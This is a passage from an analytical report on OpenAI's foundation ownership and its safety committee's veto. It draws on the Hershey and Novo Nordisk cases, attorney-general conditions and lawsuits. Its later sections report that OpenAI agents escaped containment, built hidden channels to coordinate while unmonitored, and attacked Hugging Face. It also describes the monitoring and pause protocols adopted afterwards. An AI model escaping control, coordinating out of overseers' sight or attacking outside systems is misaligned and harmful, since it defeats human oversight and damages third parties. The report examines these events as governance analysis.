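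This is fairly good evidence that a charity with most of its money in one company can make its managers cautious. But the successor was protecting the school's income rather than people whom chocolate might harm. This situation resembles the fourth case in the table of release decisions, where the harm falls mainly on the company.

In July 2002, the trustees decided that so much dependence was unsafe and announced a plan to sell the trust's controlling interest. News of the plan raised the share price from $62.50 to $78.30. The chewing-gum company Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for Hershey, according to Lincoln Daily News. Many people in the town of Hershey opposed a sale, and so did Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor. He argued that a sale would harm the local community and persuaded a court to block it temporarily. The trustees abandoned the plan, and the share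 price fell to $65.

Klick and Sitkoff estimated the loss with an event study, which compares a share's price change with the change predicted from the wider market. The price rose over 25 percent more than predicted when the trustees announced the plan, and fell nearly 12 percent more than predicted after they abandoned it. The researchers estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion in shareholder value, including roughly $850 million belonging to the trust. In their view, the attorney general had harmed the children he was supposed to protect.

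Hansmann and Thomsen are skeptical of the estimate because it comes from one event at one company. They point out that Hershey's shares did much better than its industry and the wider market in the four years around the failed sale. Buyers also commonly pay extra for control, so the price could have jumped even if the trust had been an excellent owner. The estimate is better evidence of what the trust gave up by keeping control than of how badly it had run the company.

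The case weakens the claim that a foundation will hold on to its company because it doesn't need to sell. The trustees put Hershey up for sale voluntarily, because relying on one company was risky. This reason applies even more strongly to the OpenAI Foundation. When Klick and Sitkoff were writing, the trust held a little over half its wealth in Hershey shares.

The OpenAI Foundation can sell its ordinary shares and keep control through its Class N stock. The Hershey trustees, by contrast, planned to sell their votes together with their shares, so the town feared losing control of its main employer.

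The Hershey case also shows that a state official can make a charity give up a large sum for the sake of people it doesn't directly serve. The attorney general told the court that the public was the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, which strongly criticizes him. An attorney general could use similar reasoning to defend a costly safety veto, but also to protect jobs in an election year, as critics believe this one did.

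### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

Of the Danish companies, Novo Nordisk, which sells the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has an ownership structure particularly close to OpenAI's. Through an investment company, the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares but holds more than 70 percent of the votes. The foundation spends its income on health, science and other charitable work.

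In 2025, Novo Nordisk was losing customers to its American competitor Eli Lilly. In May, Novo Nordisk removed its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, over concerns that it was losing its early lead in obesity drugs, according to Jacobsen (2025), in *Novo Nordisk Chair Helge Lund and six other board members*. By October, its share price had fallen more than 40 percent since the start of the year, according to the website Parameter.

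On 21 October, seven members of Novo Nordisk's board announced that they would leave, including the chair, Helge Lund, and every director who was neither elected by employees nor connected with the owner. Lund said in the company's announcement that the board had proposed adding a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted to replace more of the board. Because the foundation controlled most of the votes, the directors called a special shareholders' meeting and decided to leave.

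In its statement, the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said it wanted new skills and perspectives on the board to help the new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, carry out his plans. It also wanted the company to regain its "growth momentum". The foundation didn't want to wait five months for the next regular meeting because the company's business was changing quickly. The statement doesn't mention the share price. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation* connects the foundation's push with a year of falling share prices and changes in management. That connection is plausible, since the share price reflected the same loss of customers.

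The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the Novo Nordisk Foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined the company's board as an observer when the chief executive changed. Shareholders elected him on 14 November, and he planned to serve for two or three years while he found a successor. The foundation then had two representatives on the board, Sørensen and Kasim Kutay, who runs its investment company. That may be few enough to fit Hansmann and Thomsen's advice, but they have in mind a more detached supervisor than a former chief executive who leads both boards.

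This case is evidence that a foundation can use its control over a company in practice. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which held about the same share of its company as the OpenAI Foundation did at the recapitalization, forced out the chair and most of the directors in a public dispute with them. It did so even though they had overseen years of exceptional growth. The OpenAI Foundation could do much the same if OpenAI Group's directors ignored the committee.

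But the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power to make the company grow faster. It has existed since 1924, no bidder can take over its company, and nobody can demand a dividend from it. It still acted within months when a competitor took the lead. This may well have been right for a long-term owner, since customers who switch to another drug may not come back. The same reasoning could lead such an owner to oppose delaying an AI release.

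### From patience to refusal

An owner can be willing to wait for profits but unwilling to give them up. A company that spends 15 years developing a drug before it earns anything still expects to profit. When a committee refuses to release a dangerous model, the company may never recover the lost sales, and the people this decision protects may never know they were in danger.

In the decision rule, patience affects *v*, the value the company gains from a release, and *L*, the value it loses if the harm occurs. A patient owner gives more weight to distant lawsuits and lost customers, which makes *L* larger. This favors caution when a release brings profit soon and damage later. But patience doesn't make the owner care more about *H*, the harm to the public, so it doesn't solve the problem of disasters that mainly hurt outsiders.

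Competition can make a patient owner less willing to delay a release than an impatient one. Suppose a delay permanently drives away customers who bring in $100 million in profit a year. An owner who discounts future profits at 7 percent a year values the loss at about $1.4 billion, while one who discounts at 14 percent values it at about $0.7 billion. A foundation's long horizon therefore makes its veto more expensive to use, rather than protecting it, if AI customers stay with whichever company releases a capable model first. The effect is small if they switch suppliers easily and often, because the loss is then temporary.

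Studies of safety would be more useful than this kind of reasoning, but Thomsen and colleagues note that most research on foundation-owned companies has concerned financial performance. Neither of the two Danish studies measured recalls, injuries or pollution. The closest evidence is about employees. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, expected the owners' financial interest to carry less weight in foundation-owned companies and other groups to have more influence. They found that German foundation-owned companies employed more labor than similar companies, which is consistent with this. However, employees can argue for their interests inside the company, while someone harmed by a model's misuse may have no connection with OpenAI. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* claims more broadly that foundation ownership advances environmental and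 social performance, but it argues from examples such as the Spanish infrastructure company ACS and doesn't compare similar companies.

Researchers could test the safety claim more directly. Several foundations own drugmakers, whose products can injure people and whose recalls are public. A study could compare these drugmakers' recalls with those of similar companies, as Wowak and colleagues did for companies whose chief executives had stock options. A better study would find cases in which a company had early signs that a profitable drug was dangerous, and measure how long foundation-owned and other companies took to withdraw it.

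Even a favorable result might not apply to OpenAI, because the Danish companies depend far less on outside investors. They borrow little, and Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their own growth. OpenAI Group has to keep selling shares to cover its losses. Investors can't take control from the Foundation, but if they expect the committee to hold models back, they can refuse to buy shares or insist on a lower price. The Foundation's patience doesn't protect the company from investors who want results before the next funding round. If OpenAI Group earned enough to finance its own models, the Danish evidence would be a much better guide to how the Foundation might behave.

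## Legal rules meant to keep money out of safety decisions

A Danish foundation can weigh its company's profits against its other purposes, but OpenAI's directors are supposed to consider only the mission, not profits, when they decide safety questions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI put this rule into OpenAI Group's charter before they agreed not to oppose the recapitalization. A committee that followed the rule would give no weight to the Foundation's endowment, however large the Foundation's stake.

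### What the rule excludes and whom it binds

Under paragraph 8 of the California memorandum, OpenAI Group's board may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes a nearly identical condition from Delaware.

The words about stockholders echo Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations. By default, directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' pecuniary interests against its public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The mission-only rule bars directors from considering the stockholders' pecuniary interests when safety is at issue. The Foundation is a stockholder, so on its face the rule excludes the Foundation's gains as well as Microsoft's.

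"Any other interest" also covers private investments. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page critical of the company, reports that committee member Adam D'Angelo owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the California memorandum. D'Angelo may not let those shares or the endowment affect a safety decision.

It is less clear whether the rule binds the whole committee. The rule is in OpenAI Group's charter and is directed at the company's board, where committee members Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have no vote. Under paragraph 8, the rule also applies "in connection with all actions and decisions" of the committee's members. This could mean that the members must follow the rule, or only that OpenAI Group's directors must follow it when they respond to the committee.

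The broader reading is more convincing. Paragraph 8 cites Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter assign some of a board's powers and duties to other people. It would also be strange to forbid the company's board to think about money while letting the body that holds the veto do so. But no court appears to have interpreted the rule. If the narrower reading is right, Kolter and Christiano have only the general duties in paragraph 5, which requires the Foundation's directors to further the mission and act with loyalty and care but doesn't expressly forbid them to consider the endowment.

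### Whether grants count as part of the mission

A director could accept the rule and still claim that future grants are part of the mission. OpenAI (2025) gave this argument some support when it wrote in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general that a large shareholding would give the nonprofit resources for programs "consistent with the Nonprofit's mission".

The rule's wording counts against this director. If the Foundation's gains counted as part of the mission because it planned to spend them well, the ban on considering stockholders' interests would hardly restrict the Foundation. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a clause without effect. The attorneys general knew the Foundation would own about a quarter of the company and made no exception for it. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, also wanted to keep the company's financial interests from diluting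 what her office called the "public safety mission", according to Delaware News.

The nonprofit has described that mission differently in its tax filings, which Alnoor Ebrahim compares in The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. In its 2023 mission statement, the nonprofit promised AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It left out "safely" in the filing for 2024. This probably doesn't change the rule, because paragraph 3 of the memorandum defines the mission by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax forms. However, the newer statement would better support a director who wanted to argue that something other than safety served the mission.

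The rule is harder to apply to an argument about the company's finances. A director might say that OpenAI needs the revenue from a release to pay for research and stay ahead of less careful competitors, and that the mission depends on both. The director could argue this without mentioning any stockholder's gain.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* replies that building AGI is only one means of carrying out the mission. It quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI has also promised, in the OpenAI Charter, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead. The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles, separate from the company's certificate of incorporation. The California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish these principles, but Not For Private Gain points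 out that the promise would bind the company legally only if the certificate included it, which it doesn't. A director who treated OpenAI's commercial success as necessary for the mission would therefore be stretching the rule, but a court might not find that he had broken it.

### What counts as a safety issue

The rule applies only to "safety and security issues", which the memorandum doesn't define. Anything the committee decides in its official role counts automatically, so the rule covers a release that the committee has reviewed. For other matters, OpenAI Group's directors would have to decide whether safety is involved. If they treat a matter as a budget or product decision, the default balance applies and they may consider the stockholders' financial interests.

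Many decisions could be classed as either safety or business decisions. The number of engineers who monitor AI agents affects both safety and costs, and so does the length of a pause after a failed test. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days after its agents had crashed an internal server, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Not For Private Gain considers resuming the tests a safety decision, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the people who decided to do so thought the mission-only rule applied. The group has also asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and it regrets that the rule doesn't expressly cover lobbying.

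OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the contract that gives the committee its approval right. By September 2026, it had neither published the contract nor confirmed that it was still in force. Paragraph 9 requires an approval right "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". If the committee previously asked for delays and the company agreed, the contract may guarantee only that, which would fit Kolter's description of a power to "request" delays. Paragraph 11, which lets the committee require safeguards, suggests a stronger right.

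The contract also has an unusual weakness, which is that nearly the same people could approve it for both parties and later amend it the same way. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI must promptly send the attorney general any material amendment, but it has to give notice beforehand only if the amendment materially changes the committee's authority.

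### Proving what a director considered

The mission-only rule governs what directors consider when they decide, and a director who gave weight to the share price would be unlikely to write it down. A release also nearly always has a permissible justification. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that broad access to AI makes society safer. They compare it to the way seat belts and traffic laws made cars safer without stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who wants a higher share price can justify a release with the same safety argument as a director who believes it.

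Delaware courts ordinarily presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information, and they leave a decision alone unless a challenger shows otherwise. Challengers often do this by showing that a director stood to gain personally. Almost all the Foundation's wealth depends on the company, which gives it an institutional conflict of interest. But committee members gain nothing personally from the endowment, so a judge applying the usual conflict test could still consider them disinterested.

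Asking the directors under oath might not help either. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment recognized only a small part of their own bias, and a committee member could likewise answer honestly and still be wrong.

An attorney general would have a stronger case with documents, such as an email that mentioned the next funding round while the committee was reviewing a model, or a record showing that someone dropped a test after an executive complained about the launch date. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require a written record, made at the time of each important safety decision, showing that the committee considered only the mission. An investigator could then check whether the committee applied the same reasoning to a valuable model as to a minor one. But a committee with good lawyers could write acceptable reasons every time, so the record would need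 to include the test results and any disagreements.

### The duty to protect the endowment

People who control a charity must protect its assets as well as pursue its purpose, and both attorneys general treated the Foundation's stake as an asset worth protecting. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. California agreed not to object provided the terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view". California Attorney General Rob Bonta promised in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and that OpenAI would prioritize safety. The two states helped secure a very large endowment for the Foundation and then required OpenAI to disregard it in safety decisions.

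The duty to protect the foundation's assets conflicts less with a safety veto than it seems to. The assets exist to serve the mission, so a director who gives up $3 billion to prevent a serious harm isn't wasting them. The courts' presumption of good faith would protect that director, as it protects one who approves a release. The duty has more force when the board sets a price for selling shares or decides whether to let the company give some of them away.

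Still, a director who disliked a long delay could cite this duty in the committee, and might be entitled to do so under the narrower reading of the mission-only rule. The Foundation could prevent this by adding the same rule to its own certificate of incorporation, but the California memorandum doesn't require it to.

### The supporting conditions

The attorneys general added other conditions meant to keep the Foundation's directors independent and the states informed. The table lists California's conditions, and Delaware imposed similar ones.

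| Condition | Requirement | Publicly known result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chair | The committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group | Kolter has stayed off its board |
| Second separate director | Within a year, one more Foundation director must serve only on the Foundation's board | Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 |
| Training | Directors on both boards must attend yearly training on their duties | No public confirmation by September 2026 |
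| Support | OpenAI Group must provide reasonable staff and resources without charge | No public sign of staff for the committee by September 2026 |
| Meetings | Foundation directors must be available to the attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | No public record by September 2026 |
| Notice | The Foundation must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | No known change by September 2026 |
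| Public report | OpenAI Group must report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | None by early September 2026 |

These conditions mostly deal with the overlap between the two boards. None limits the endowment or requires the Foundation to own anything besides OpenAI shares. The training is only for directors who sit on both boards, so Kolter and Christiano don't have to attend, although the Foundation's wealth could influence them just as much. OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers teach the course, which covers how the Foundation's directors can stay independent of the company.

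The support condition is stronger than its results so far suggest. If the Foundation and OpenAI Group disagree about what support the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee can't blame a lack of staff on a refusal by the company, because the board could overrule the company. But any access to advanced research and intellectual property must preserve the value of that material, and the company could cite this requirement if the committee wanted to show outside testers a model's inner workings.

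The twice-yearly meetings involve members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee. Nothing requires members of the safety committee to attend, although they know the most about release decisions. California doesn't seem to have gotten everything it wanted from the meetings. In November 2026, Bonta's office said that OpenAI hadn't answered "detailed questions" about cyberattacks by its models, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

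Advance notice gives the attorney general time to object to a change, but no right to block it. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum also requires advance notice of a change to the committee's authority, but doesn't specify how far in advance.

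The 21-day list also doesn't clearly cover an amendment that removed the mission-only rule but left the mission unchanged. Removing the rule would contradict paragraph 8, and changing the part of OpenAI Group's charter that contains it requires the Foundation's written approval. But nine of the eleven people who would give that approval also help direct OpenAI Group.

### The deadlines of October 2026

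OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025, so it had until 28 October 2026 to find a second separate director. *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that Christiano's appointment met this condition but called it the bare minimum. It also reported that the nine directors other than Christiano and Kolter still sat on both boards.

The word "current" in California's version makes the answer less certain. Paragraph 3 uses "currently" to describe the mission before the recapitalization, which suggests that the second director also had to be among the directors already on the board in October 2025. If so, OpenAI missed the deadline, because none of those directors had left OpenAI Group's board.

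Christiano satisfies the purpose of the condition, because a director who has never had duties to the company should be at least as independent as one who has just left its board. His role as an observer shouldn't disqualify him, since the chair may attend the same meetings. Delaware's announcement omits the word, so the doubt arises only in California, where the attorney general would have to decide whether his poorer fit with the condition's wording is worth a dispute.

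It is also unconfirmed whether OpenAI Group published its first annual report on time. According to Not For Private Gain, the company hadn't published one by early September 2026. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor the Associated Press mentioned a report when they covered California's lawsuit in mid-November, but they had little reason to. Paragraph 17 gives no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that "at least annually" gives it until the end of 2026.

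The report may not reveal much about the committee. The company that the committee is supposed to oversee writes the report, which only has to show progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain calls for it to state when the committee delayed releases, what resources the committee received and what the committee knew about the failures before the attack on Hugging Face. Paragraph 17 requires none of this, though it goes further than Delaware's statute, which requires public benefit corporations to report only to their shareholders, and only every two years.

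### Who can take OpenAI to court

The attorney general and the Foundation are the only parties to the California memorandum, so a customer, a researcher or the victim of a cyberattack probably couldn't enforce it. The parties agreed to take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court and can end the memorandum only if both consent in writing. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She would presumably sue in the state's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about directors' duties. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that both offices made their agreement depend on the conditions and kept the right to go to court.

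The memorandum sets no fines for breaking its conditions. A judge could probably enforce many of them by ordering OpenAI to appoint a director or hand over a document. Reversing the recapitalization would be far harder, because investors have since put more than $100 billion into the company.

Not For Private Gain thinks the attorneys general could also step in if the committee failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons. The state would then have to prove that the reasons were commercial. The group had warned in its May 2025 letter that the attorneys general can enforce the mission only through the nonprofit's board, so their oversight is weak wherever that board has little power over the company.

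On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group in the state's first major lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses generally. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without adequate oversight. Bonta also blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, but the case does not depend on proving that a Foundation director voted with the endowment in mind.

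According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders, the return of profits from any misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, which is negligible for a foundation with $190 billion. The court might count violations differently, and complying with the orders or returning profits could cost much more.

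OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. A ruling for California would make careless testing more expensive and so raise *L*, the value the company loses when its models do harm, but it might not settle what the mission-only rule means.

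### After a stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for its planned listing, according to Stan (2026) in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. Companies normally sell ordinary shares in a listing, so the Foundation could keep its Class N stock, and with it control of OpenAI Group's board, however many shares the public bought.

The committee's authority should also survive a listing, because the California memorandum has no expiry date and no clause that would end the veto at that point. But no clause expressly preserves the veto either, and the unpublished approval contract could contain its own terms for a listing. OpenAI might also reorganize its share classes before listing, though any change that materially reduced the Class N rights would need the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to the attorney general. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm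 that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will continue.

Listing on a stock exchange could make it easier for shareholders to challenge the company's decisions. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue if they believe a public benefit corporation's board has struck the wrong balance between their interests and the public's. While the company is private, they need to own at least 2 percent of its shares, worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Once it lists, shares worth $2 million are enough.

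Because the mission-only rule removes that balance from safety decisions, a shareholder who objected to a delay would have to argue that it wasn't really about safety. The shareholder would probably lose if the committee had ordered the delay, since the rule expressly covers the committee's decisions, but would have a better chance if OpenAI Group's managers had delayed the model on their own. The company might therefore prefer to have the committee order any costly delay, and shareholders would have a reason to keep the definition of a safety issue narrow.

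A public share sale could also reveal more about the veto. A company that lists in the United States has to describe its main risks to investors and generally has to file its most important contracts. A committee that can stop the company's next model is an obvious risk to investors, so the prospectus may finally show what the approval contract contains.

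## How the veto has been used, 2023 to 2026

A prospectus may eventually show what the approval contract allows the committee to do. Until then, the best evidence is how people acted when a decision was difficult. The table lists the main decisions since 2023. In the third column, "OpenAI" means the company's managers or an unsigned company statement.

| Date | Decision | Who made or announced it | The committee's known part |
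|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Dismiss Sam Altman, then take him back | The nonprofit's board | None, as it didn't exist yet |
| July 2025 | Delay an open-weight model | Altman | Undisclosed |
| Before May 2026 | Delay two unnamed models | The committee | Two formal requests |
| Mid-2026 | Offer GPT-5.6 to a limited group first | OpenAI, reportedly at the US government's request | Undisclosed |
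| August 2026 | Pause some training and slow work on Astra | OpenAI | Undisclosed |
| 3 September 2026 | Begin releasing GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Undisclosed |
| About 20 September 2026 | Pause training of the most capable models until 1 October | OpenAI | Undisclosed |
| 28 September 2026 | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Undisclosed |
| 17 November 2026 | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Undisclosed |

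### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors also had concerns about safety procedures, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Within five days the board had agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had voted against him left, but Adam D'Angelo, who now sits on the committee, stayed.

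Several of the people involved gave evidence in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who left, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model, according to a court report reposted by Sarkari Forms. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that Helen Toner, another director who left, called the nonprofit's original mission "deeply related" to safety. Altman said there had been misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust but denied trying to deceive the board, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The present committee could face the problem McCauley described, because it also relies on managers to tell it about the models they want to launch.

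The board gave way under pressure from employees and from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Most of the company's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made that threat credible by offering, according to his testimony, to create an AI project for Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and any employees who left. California Insider describes the offer as an effort to prevent OpenAI's collapse and protect Microsoft's investment.

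Some employees wanted Altman back for reasons other than money. Rosie Campbell, then an OpenAI employee, testified that she had understood his return to be the best way to keep the company from falling apart. An employee who cared about safety could reasonably have feared a collapse, because it would have scattered the researchers among companies that no nonprofit controlled.

In 2023 the nonprofit had no large endowment to protect, only its remote claim on OpenAI's profits, so it had no grants budget that a falling share price could shrink. The directors risked losing the company itself. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have built similar models there, and the board would have kept complete legal control of an almost empty company. Selling the Foundation's shares today would not protect the committee from the threat of staff leaving.

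A safety veto is milder than dismissing a chief executive, and few employees would resign because a model came out a month late. But if OpenAI Group ignored the committee, the Foundation would have to enforce the veto by replacing the company's directors, which could provoke the same resistance as in 2023. The Novo Nordisk Foundation faced less risk when it forced out its company's directors, because a drugmaker keeps its patents and factories when people leave. OpenAI's researchers could take much of what they know to a competitor.

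### Delays before the summer of 2026

The first well-known safety delay after the committee gained its authority came in July 2025 and concerned an open-weight model, whose internal numerical values anyone can download and run. OpenAI had planned to release it the following week, but Altman postponed it indefinitely for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. He explained that nobody can recall such a model after release. OpenAI released it in August.

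Altman announced this delay and spoke of what "we" needed, which could mean the company, the committee or both. Whoever decided on it, the delay provides little evidence of how the Foundation's wealth affects its use of the veto. OpenAI planned to give the model away, so a few weeks' delay cost it little revenue, and the recapitalization that gave the Foundation its shares was still three months away.

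In November 2025 O'Brien reported that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, would not say whether it had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He also said that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

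Kolter's sworn testimony is the only direct public evidence that the committee has delayed anything. He has some interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he was speaking under oath, and OpenAI's opponents in the case had good reason to look for a false statement.

His testimony suggests that the committee mostly slows releases by asking questions. When it reviews a model before launch and doesn't have enough data, it asks the company for more tests, and the launch has to wait for the results. Members who work this way never have to declare that a possible harm outweighs several billion dollars of the Foundation's money, so they may feel less financial pressure than they would in a formal vote. But the delay lasts only until the company answers the questions. If the company has produced all the data and is still determined to release a dangerous model, the committee can stop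 it only by refusing openly.

In the quoted answer, Kolter doesn't name the two models or give the dangers, the length of the delays or their dates. The dates matter most for judging the effect of the Foundation's wealth. The nonprofit had no ordinary shares in the company before 28 October 2025, so requests made before then are evidence only of how the committee behaved without that stake. A request made in early 2026 would be much more informative, because by then even a small fall in the company's valuation could cost the Foundation a billion dollars.

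The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays short enough to accept easily. Accepting a three-month delay without resistance would be much stronger evidence of respect than accepting a three-day one.

The committee's role in the releases it did not stop is just as unclear. One of these was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics accuse the company of breaking California's AI safety law with that release, which OpenAI denies. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee raised concerns about it.

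### A delay attributed to the government

OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models, in stages. In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI describes a preview during which it would keep testing and coordinate with partners before making the models more widely available. It rated all three High, its second-highest level, for hacking and for biological and chemical risks.

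The company reportedly delayed the wider release after the US government asked it to. If so, the delay shouldn't count as a use of the veto or as restraint by the company. A company has many reasons to agree to such a request, including winning future contracts and avoiding stricter rules, and this one might have agreed just as readily without a committee. The committee may also have wanted the delay, but nothing public indicates that it did.

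The later delay of Astra is easier to classify because OpenAI decided on it before telling the government. A White House official told reporters that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 tested the committee's oversight of safety practices rather than its veto, because it happened during internal testing and no release was under review.

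Two months earlier, models in training had found a way to reach the internet without permission, and from 12 May agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team at the company noticed the messages that month but didn't understand their importance. In early July, OpenAI accidentally erased the board while rebuilding a server that the agents had crashed. Within three days, the agents had found another way to communicate. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, which lasted a weekend.

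OpenAI normally monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of bad behavior, but it has acknowledged that these monitors weren't running on the tests in question. Not For Private Gain reports that one employee admitted "related incidents have been happening for a while". A committee that oversees safety practices would want to hear about repeated incidents of this kind.

It isn't publicly known whether the committee heard about them. If managers told it nothing before July, it lacked a reliable way to learn of failures inside the company. If managers told the committee and it let the tests continue, its judgment was at fault. The committee could also have received a reassuring summary, since the staff who linked the suspicious activity to a test in June thought the test could go on. These possibilities call for different remedies.

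The Foundation's wealth explains little about why the hacking tests in June weren't stopped. Stopping a few of them might have delayed an unreleased model somewhat, but it wouldn't have taken a product away from customers and would barely have affected the share price. Anthropic and Meta have also reported models that broke into other organizations' systems during tests, and neither company has a foundation like OpenAI's. Those incidents began when testers mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws to escape. Despite that difference, weak monitoring and thin staffing look like better explanations than a committee's reluctance to lose money.

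Since the attack, OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity more broadly and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The committee has not published a separate report on its oversight of the investigation into the attack.

### The pauses of August

OpenAI's managers responded to the attack by slowing their own work. They stopped running advanced models in research systems where the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. They soon allowed code to run again in a safer way, then checked the remaining work case by case.

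On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Critical is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets risk thresholds and the safeguards required at each. The policy calls for stopping further development when a model reaches that level, and the company said it would slow work on Astra until it had suitable protections.

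Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave details. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run, and much of the training and testing of Astra was on hold until that work could move to more secure systems.

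The company said these measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model now took about a fifth as much computing power as running it. So OpenAI did restrain itself, and it did so while preparing for a stock market listing. The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* points out that the company also had strong competitors, which gave it plenty of reasons to move fast.

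The August statement gives the company's safety, security and research teams the power to stop dangerous activity, and doesn't mention the committee. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, these teams are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This division of labor is sensible, because part-time directors can't respond to an alert in half an hour. But it means that employees, who often own shares, make the most urgent decisions.

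OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company took the measures because it wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood its models' abilities, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the changes as a wider tightening of standards, not only a reaction to the attack. In both cases, managers were explaining decisions that management had made.

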